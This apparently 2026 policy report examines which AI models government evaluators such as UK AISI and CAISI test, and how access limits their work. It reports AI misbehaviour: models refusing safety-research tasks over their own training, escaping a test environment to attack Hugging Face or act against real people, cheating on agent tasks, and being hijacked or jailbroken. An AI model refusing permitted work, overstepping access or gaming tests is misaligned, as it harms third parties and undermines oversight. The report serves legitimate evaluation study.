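# Which AI systems government safety bodies should evaluate, and how access limits their tests

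## How governments came to test AI models

A government evaluator is a state body that tests AI models itself instead of relying on what developers say the models can do. The best-known examples are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, a small US center inside the standards agency NIST. They test mainly for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they try to get past the protections that developers put around those abilities. Most of their work is on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

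One reason for governments to test AI models is to verify companies' own results. When the UK set up its institute in 2023, most testing of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the UK's science and technology department, observed that no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. Another reason is that some tests require secret knowledge. It is hard to grade a model's advice on making a nerve agent without knowing which advice would work, and the people who know that tend to work for governments.

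The founding paper also states that the institute is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and does not designate any system as "safe". The last restriction follows from the limits of testing. If a model guides a tester through a working cyberattack, it has that ability, but if it fails to, it may lack the ability or the tester may have tested it badly. Testers call a result that misses an existing dangerous ability a false negative.

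### What the tests consist of

The cheapest test is a question set. The evaluator writes hundreds of questions on subjects such as virology or software flaws, puts them to the model automatically and scores the answers against a key. The evaluator can then run the same set on later models and compare the scores. But a question set measures only what a model knows, so a model that passes a written exam on growing viruses might still be little help to a beginner whose cell cultures keep dying.

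In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. A chemist or a professional hacker works with the model for hours or days, follows up on its answers and judges whether the advice would work in practice. This finds things that a fixed list of questions misses, but the results depend a good deal on who the experts are.

Agent tasks test whether a model can do something by itself. The tester gives it tools (a command line, perhaps a browser) and a goal, such as taking control of a server on a practice network, then checks whether it succeeded. These tests take more work than they may seem to. According to IFP, a Washington think tank that estimated the cost of CAISI's work in 2026, testers have to experiment with the software around the model to find the setup in which it performs best. They then have to read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it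 solved the problem by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty. Models can also cheat on these tasks, and CAISI has published a research post on the problem.

The uplift study, which measures how much a model helps a novice, is the test closest to what governments worry about. Researchers recruit people with little training, give some of them the model and the others only ordinary resources such as a search engine, and set both groups the same task. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. These studies are slow and expensive because they need human subjects. The methods are still unsettled, and NIST is taking public comments on a draft guide to these studies until February 2027.

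Evaluators test safeguards by trying to get past a model's refusals and filters, as a determined user might. According to an article from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, UK AISI tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025 and found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users get help in developing biological weapons. OpenAI fixed all of them before the release. Pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model's public release, is attractive because the developer can still make changes easily.

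The result of a test can depend on whether the tester has a model or a system. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with its tools, instructions, filters and interface. A filter can block an answer that the model would otherwise have given, so a tester who has only the system may learn little about what the model could do for someone who got around the filter.

Every test of ability also depends on elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give. A tester who writes careless prompts or gives the agent poor tools gets a low score that is falsely reassuring. DSIT's founding paper already listed the gap between what systems can do and what evaluators measure among the new institute's research problems.

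How well a tester can draw out a model's abilities depends on access. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, roughly as a paying customer can. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words, or some of its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs). With white-box access, the tester can examine activations and gradients (which show how the output would shift if the model's learned numbers changed) and can retrain the model. *AI Safety Institutes*, an early comparison of the new bodies on the OECD's AI policy site, warned that the basic access companies had volunteered might be too little for thorough evaluations.

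A government does not need permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers set during training), run it and alter it. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer decides how much a tester sees.

### From Bletchley to the renamings

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and announced the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. At the summit, a group of leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed that governments should test their models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding and did not specify which models governments would test, how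 early, or with what access.

Testing started slowly. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the large developers had still not let the UK institute test models before release. Testing moved faster once there were written agreements. The US had set up its own AI Safety Institute at NIST, which in August 2024 signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, identifies two gaps in those early agreements: they did not provide for public reporting of the tests, and they left out some of the frontier companies.

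In the first joint test of an unreleased model by two governments, the US and UK institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, about a year after Bletchley. They published the results in November and a second report, on their joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1, in December. Both tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. In November 2024 the US also hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in San Francisco.

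In February 2025 the UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. In a letter that year, a DSIT minister described the institute's close work with the defense ministry's science laboratory and its ties to the National Cyber Security Centre. In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department presented the change as a break with regulation and censorship carried out in the name of national security, and tasked the center with finding vulnerabilities in US and foreign systems.

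The latest renaming has less to do with testing. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing about it still uses the older abbreviation. The international network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

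*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article on the AI policy news site Transformer, cites two people familiar with the US center who said it had carried on testing frontier models much as before. The center's stated list of subjects did change. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's current description of itself, stresses "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also includes assessing adversaries' systems, including for possible backdoors, and, oddly for a testing body, defending American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

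### The evaluators and their powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the larger of the two main bodies and says it has over 100 technical staff. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026, it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. It cannot compel developers to do anything, but OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreements with it under which they share models before release. In July 2026 a minister said that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for it, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

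CAISI has much less money than UK AISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11.0 million and the request for fiscal 2027 at $28.0 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, while IFP estimates about $15 million by adding a year's share of a loan from a federal technology fund. In July, before the October announcement, Transformer estimated that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

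Even so, CAISI gets a lot of testing done. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The same announcement added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with agreements. A spokesperson told Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the older arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on updated terms. NIST adds that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, so a voluntary arrangement does not have to be a shallow one. (The counts of 30 and 40 are not a ranking, since one body is counting models and the other evaluations, and neither figure shows how deep the tests went.)

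CAISI's weak point is its standing inside its own government. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary that the center lost one director in April after four days and the next in July after three months. A November 2026 Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The PBS News version, *AP sources* (2026), adds that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some of the center's work has still appeared on NIST's news page, which has entries on Chinese models released as late as August 2026 and the draft guide to uplift studies. But others will find it harder to rely on an evaluator whose findings reach the public only sometimes.

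CAISI also cannot compel access. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, created a second channel alongside CAISI. In this channel, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out reading this as authority for a mandatory license or preclearance. The administration finalized the details in August but had not published them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

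The European Union's AI Office is the exception because it enforces a law, the AI Act, and can demand information from developers and penalize those who refuse. It is mainly a regulator, and testing is only part of its job.

Many other countries have similar bodies. Japan's AI Safety Institute sits in a government information technology agency and mostly writes guidance on how to evaluate and red-team models. Singapore gave the role to a research center at Nanyang Technological University, which works on testing methods. South Korea placed its institute in a state electronics research laboratory, where it evaluates risks and does research. Canada's institute, also called CAISI, mainly funds and coordinates safety research. France's INESIA brings together existing state bodies for cybersecurity, measurement and computer science. India runs its institute as a hub, with universities and other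 partners carrying out the projects. In November 2025, Australia announced an institute to advise the government on emerging risks. None of these seven bodies has its own power to make a developer hand over a closed model. Kenya was a founding member of the international network, and according to CEPA, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since the network's launch in 2024.

### Why evaluators have to choose

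Staff is the first constraint. IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan asks of it. A minimal version, estimated at $26 million, could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most critical risks but would have to drop many other tasks. The 2027 budget request would pay for roughly the minimal version, if Congress grants it. UK AISI is better off, but a careful test of one model can occupy specialists in several fields at once, and developers do not space out their releases to match its capacity.

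An evaluator without legal powers can test a closed model only if the developer agrees. The Congressional Research Service noted that under the US framework, a major developer that declines leaves a gap in coverage. Developers also choose which governments get access. When Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release in 2026, UK AISI was, by CEPA's account, the only body outside the US that got access to judge its safety. Institutes in other countries had to rely on what Anthropic, the British or the Americans were willing to share.

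Many of the models that matter also come from abroad. For Britain, these include nearly all closed frontier models, which American companies build under American law. For the US, they are mainly Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Because that model is open-weight, CAISI could examine it without asking Z.ai, but only once anyone else could download it too. A national evaluator therefore has to decide whose models to assign its staff to, based partly on how much it can learn with the access it is likely to get.

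## The case for testing the leading companies' models before release

UK AISI and CAISI both act on the view that a government evaluator should start with the leading companies' newest models and test them before public release. New abilities tend to appear first in the most advanced models, so those models are the most likely to surprise a government. A warning is also most useful while the developer can still act on it, for instance by strengthening a filter, limiting which customers get the model first or delaying the launch.

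The case for testing the leading companies' models before release is that a small staff can do the most good there. A test's value depends on the chance that the model has a dangerous ability no one has measured yet, and on the chance that finding it leads to action. If, for illustration, the first chance is one in ten for a new frontier model and a warning leads to a fix half the time, testing the model has at most a 5% chance of averting a dangerous release. Testing a model that has been on sale for a year will usually do less, because customers and researchers have already found out much of what it can do. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them, so a later finding may help defenders prepare but cannot change the release.

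The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, wanted to keep Britain and the world from being "caught off guard by uncertain progress at the frontier of AI", and hoped that better tests would give governments and companies early warning. CAISI's aims are more national. NIST expects the center's agreements with companies to lead to voluntary product improvements, but also to show the government where the US stands in international AI competition, so pre-release tests are partly a way to learn how advanced American companies' models are. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, made an economic argument in June's *CAISI Letter*, saying that more high-quality research from the center would strengthen American developers of models and benchmarks.

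### How UK AISI picks its models

The British institute set out its criteria in February 2024, when it had about two dozen researchers. It said that it could not evaluate every released model and would choose among them by the estimated risk that a system has harmful abilities. The estimate was based partly on the computing power used in training and how accessible the model was likely to be.

Training compute helps an evaluator plan before it has seen the model, because more compute has generally meant more ability and the developer knows the figure before anyone runs a test. It is still a rough guide, since better training methods can produce the same ability with less compute, and a model can gain a good deal from tools that its developer adds afterwards. Accessibility matters because a model that anyone can download will reach more would-be attackers than one that a company offers to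 fifty vetted customers. The AI Safety Institute called these measures proxies and said it intended to develop more rigorous ones. It also said it would consider both openly released and restricted models, so the criteria favor advanced models of either kind.

The institute also sets priorities within each test. Its automated question sets are "broad but shallow", and it uses the results to decide which abilities its human experts should probe. In 2024 its tests covered chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards.

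One of the institute's early results shows why an evaluator would keep moving to the newest models. Its researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a set of language models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. An evaluator that had studied only the 2021 models would have badly underestimated the 2023 ones. Another early project, with the company Faculty AI, tested safeguards. Basic prompting broke them immediately, and more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours. Evaluators can find such weaknesses quickly, which is an argument for testing safeguards before release.

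The AI Security Institute does not appear to have revised these criteria on the government's web page, which still carries only its original date. Its work has changed more. An early post from the institute reported results for four large language models and "several pre-deployment tests", and by the summer of 2026 the institute was also assessing a Chinese model jointly with CAISI. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the institute published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. The guidance seems to be more about how to test than about which companies' models to choose.

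In the same 2024 statement, the institute again declined to certify any model as safe, and it did not guarantee that its feedback to developers is accurate. It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it publishes only a selection of results. This is reasonable, but it gives outsiders little information for judging how thorough a particular test was.

### What the companies agree to

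CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are the clearest public description of how pre-release testing works in the US. They allow the center to evaluate models before and after release and do other research with the companies. CAISI has also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan.

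Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, which lets it measure a model's ability separately from its refusals. CAISI can then test the version meant for customers to see how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Both results matter because a highly capable model with good safeguards calls for different action than a weak model with poor ones.

Experts from other parts of government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agencies with national security expertise that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow work in classified settings. NIST describes CAISI's mandate as leading *unclassified* evaluations, so CAISI presumably depends on other agencies for much of the classified work.

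Testing after release is also useful because developers keep changing their systems, and a new tool or a weaker filter can make an old result misleading. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some before a model's release and some after. NIST did not say how many were of unreleased models, how long before release companies provide their models, or what happens when CAISI and a company disagree about a result.

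Companies also benefit from this testing. In *Advancing AI evaluation*, its account of its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, Microsoft says it expects that combining government expertise with its own experience of running AI at large scale will help it anticipate risks to national security and public safety. A company also has a commercial interest in telling customers that government experts have examined its model. That interest may keep it cooperating, but it is also a reason to treat the company's own summary of the test with some care.

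### The June order and the August framework

The executive order of June 2026 added a second arrangement, which the National Security Agency dominates. President Trump declined to sign an earlier version on May 21 because he did not want to hinder America's lead over China, PBS reported. The rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days. It also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

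A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development will count as "covered" under the NSA's classified cyber tests. If it does, the developer can work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early and can use it to find and fix their own weaknesses.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe it as notice before public release. The government might therefore see the model well over 30 days before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum and the White House set no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the terms.

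The order is narrower than CAISI's agreements in that only cyber ability makes a model "covered". A model that was unusually good at helping someone grow a virus but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the arrangement. The order does not mention CAISI by name, though NIST's director has a consulting role through the commerce secretary.

Officials had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework that would put this into practice. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that, according to an official, they had finished it. But the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On August 4 officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others. *White House won't publicly release AI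 model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described the text at that meeting as a draft, so it was not entirely clear whether the framework was final.

The administration did not explain the secrecy, and Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid comment from outside researchers, or something else. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do well or badly on them. That reasoning applies less clearly to the rules on who takes part and what happens afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that the government keep the tests classified but publish a regularly updated threshold of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether they face a review.

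TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) cites an Axios report that the framework applies only to closed models. The exemption for open models is probably meant to help their American developers compete with Chinese ones. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

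The evaluators' own argument for testing before release also counts against exempting open-weight models. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add a filter after launch, but it cannot do either for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A warning before release is therefore more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one of equal ability. The exemption is easier to defend if open models are well behind closed ones, because a government would already have seen most of their abilities. That defense weakens as the gap narrows, and it does not cover abilities that a user can add by retraining the model.

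The framework's text was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The administration had asked companies not to give Britain new models before release, but reportedly dropped that request in October. The White House had also turned to self-regulation. At the end of September, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a plan built around internal controls and independent audits. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

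At the start of December 2026, the US had CAISI's agreements, an NSA-led framework, and a set of company promises. The outline of CAISI's agreements is public, but the framework's text was not public when last reported, and no inspector is known to check whether the companies keep their promises.

### What the tests have changed

The effect of pre-release testing is easiest to see when a tester finds a specific flaw, as UK AISI did with GPT-5 in 2025, and the developer fixes it before launch. The 2026 cases are larger, but the effect is less clear.

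In April the AI Security Institute published an evaluation of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had already decided not to release generally. The institute found continued improvement in the model's cyber abilities. The test served more as a check on Anthropic's decision than as a cause of it. An outside check is still useful because a developer that announces its model is too dangerous to sell also promotes the model, intentionally or not.

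UK AISI also tested that month for a less familiar danger, that a model would quietly sabotage AI safety research. In a case study by Souly and four colleagues, which Nexairi summarizes, the institute tested four models, including a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers confirmed no cases of deliberate sabotage. However, the Opus preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused safety-related tasks, citing concerns about the direction of the research, its scope or their own involvement in training. The models could not reliably tell the tests from real use, which gives the result some weight, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better. But four models in one type of setting can support only a limited conclusion. Opus 4.5 had been on the market for months when the study was published, so publication came too late to warn anyone before the release, though the institute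 may have told Anthropic about its findings earlier.

The largest intervention used a different legal tool, export controls, which are legal limits on supplying a technology to foreigners. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed them on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of concerns about the models' hacking abilities, which effectively took both off the market. The government and the company worked on the models' security, and the department lifted the controls after about two weeks. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested both its earlier and its new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

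This is good evidence that a government can get safeguards changed, but weaker evidence for pre-release testing, because the public already had access when the controls arrived. The public account of CAISI's verdict also comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting it favorably. If the earlier safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is unclear why the models had to come off the market. The concern may have been mainly about what the models could do without their safeguards, or different parts of the government may have disagreed.

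Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's abilities. At the government's request, it replaced its planned open launch with a preview for a small group of trusted partners, which began on June 26. OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the release. Officials therefore changed when a leading model was released and who could use it first. Neither OpenAI nor the government has said publicly what officials found, or whether OpenAI changed the model during those 13 days.

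Outsiders can't easily judge from this evidence how well the system works. The named models in the evaluations NIST lists for 2026 are Chinese, and the latest pre-release test of an American model on the list was conducted jointly with Britain in 2024. CAISI may well have prevented serious problems in private, but a government that wants others to rely on its tests will eventually have to show some of them.

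### The weakness of a voluntary system

The most common objection is that only volunteers get tested. CAISI's agreements cover five companies, and Meta is not one of them. A company that expects a bad result or dislikes delay can stay away. Companies can also leave at a government's suggestion. For example, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic declined to submit models to UK AISI twice within a month in 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that even a willing company's model will fall outside the new US framework if the definition of a covered model is too narrow.

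Evaluators can argue that they do not need agreements with every company. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, and CAISI has agreements with all three. If surprises are most likely in the most advanced models, a few agreements can cover most of them. This works as long as the same few companies lead and remain willing to take part. It works poorly if a less cautious company catches up quickly, and that is the company a government would most want to examine.

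Another objection is that the developer decides when the tester gets the model, which version and for how long. Under the order, government access is subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements, so officials could learn something important and be unable to publish it. The evaluators' best reply is that the companies already give them versions without safeguards, which no ordinary customer gets. A company that cooperates reluctantly under legal pressure might provide as little as it can, whereas one that expects useful feedback has a reason to help the tester find problems. UK AISI also keeps its methods private, so a developer that controls access does not automatically control the tests.

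Governments can distort the tests too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on developers for money, do the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. Critics of CAISI's informal link to the White House told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Both seem possible, and without published results it would be hard to tell which had happened.

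The last main objection is that developers don't have to act on the findings. UK AISI calls itself "a secondary check" and leaves release decisions to developers, and CAISI describes improvements as voluntary. They reply that a company rarely wants to launch a product with a serious known flaw. The GPT-5 case supports this for flaws that are easy to fix, but the reply is less convincing when a finding would cost a company months of sales. A warning can still be useful if the developer ignores it. Under the June order, the government is setting up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software weaknesses, so knowing what a model can attack may help hospitals and banks patch their systems before the model is released.

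In the US, the events of June cast doubt on the claim that the system is voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order created an involuntary preapproval system in practice. An article from the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, reaches the same conclusion, arguing that after the action against Anthropic, no company could treat a government request as optional. (Conner wrote both this article and the October list of open questions, so the two are not independent.) Just Security points out that the order could not lawfully have imposed licensing without statutory authority. But the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market without a licensing rule, by using export controls.

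This makes test results matter more than the agreements suggest, and it may make them harder to get. A company that shares a model with its safeguards removed trusts the government to use the results to improve the product. If the company believes a bad score could keep the product off the market for two weeks, it has a reason to share a tamer version or to share the model later. Clear public rules about what follows from a finding would reduce that fear. They would also let people see whether the government was punishing a company for its politics instead of its model.

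Testing before release can also come too late or be unavailable. In July OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped a testing environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which models under test had gained unauthorized access to other organizations. In these cases, testing that began at public launch would have come too late. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to take action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October. Developers kept releasing models in the meantime, and an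 evaluator cannot later make up a pre-release test that it misses during such a pause.

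## The case for testing foreign and open-weight models

The first reason to test foreign and open-weight models is that some of their developers have made no commitments to governments. CAISI's five agreements are all with American-owned companies, so they don't include Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the Chinese companies whose open-weight models have come closest to the frontier. The US framework for pre-release review also reportedly leaves out open models.

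Open-weight models are also harder to control after release. The developer can't recall them, monitor their use or ban customers, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says stripping the safeguards from the newest model from Z.ai, a Chinese company, costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

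Foreign models can be widely used in the evaluator's own country. The House committees collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. Much of that use is hard to trace, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. Adoption can also be quick. Mozilla's chief technology officer switched to Moonshot's Kimi K3 for many everyday tasks within days of its launch, according to AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). Criminals can use these models too. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that hackers who broke into several large South Korean banks in the fall of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

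Companies' agreements cover foreign and open-weight models least, and testers can examine these models most deeply. An evaluator with the weights needs no one's permission for white-box access. It can retrain the model, inspect its activations and repeat tests as often as it likes, and the developer cannot supply a tamer version or demand a nondisclosure agreement. Small institutes can do this too. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has no power over any developer, published its own evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October 2026 and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

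Most of this argument applies to open-weight models from any country. OpenAI, an American company, cannot recall its open-weight model gpt-oss either. Foreign origin matters mainly because the evaluator has less influence over a foreign developer and knows less about how it made the model.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, in response to an instruction in the administration's AI plan to study Chinese frontier models. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

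Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran local copies of the weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service. This keeps private test questions away from the developer and ensures nobody changes the model during testing.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. In scores CAISI published later, GPT-5 got 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and V3.1 got 40.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, they got 89.8% and 89.0%, so a tester who asked only knowledge questions would have seen almost no difference.

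The security results were worse for DeepSeek. One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In another test, which used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals), R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested for political bias, and NIST says DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

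In December 2025, CAISI published its next evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It judged the model the most capable from China at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The most useful finding was probably that an English-only test would have missed most of the model's censorship. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic.

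In CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. V4 performed about as well as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, but on CAISI's own set it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The results differ partly because developers can choose which scores to show and public questions can end up in training data. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. One of these, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language. V4 scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, while on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, they scored 90% and 96%.

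CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) was less one-sided than its report on DeepSeek. It found that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against the model. Attacks that CAISI's automated system tailored to each model took longer to work on GLM-5.2 than on other open-weight models, but longer still on closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with a plainly malicious purpose, but it never refused any of ten neutrally worded tasks that required building a working attack on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

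CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran the model on servers it rented. But it did not test a version with the refusals removed, and it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested in 2026, and says its setup probably underestimates them slightly. Both bodies could have tested the models more thoroughly without anyone's permission, so their published results don't yet show what full access would reveal.

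### Measuring how far open models trail

Evaluators often express the gap between open and closed models in months. In July 2026 UK AISI published results on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The institute then matched each open model to a closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between their releases.

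GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. UK AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. From these results, the institute estimated the gap at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

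The estimate of 4 to 7 months may understate how far DeepSeek lags. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking even when it came out. The institute treats its cyber range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results, because it has fewer ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

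CAISI uses a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all its results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and every additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. CAISI then plots ability against release date and measures a Chinese model's lag as the time since American models were at the same level. It gave V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

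The evaluators applied these methods to different tasks, which accounts for some of the spread in their results:

| Open-weight model | Tester and tasks | Comparable closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
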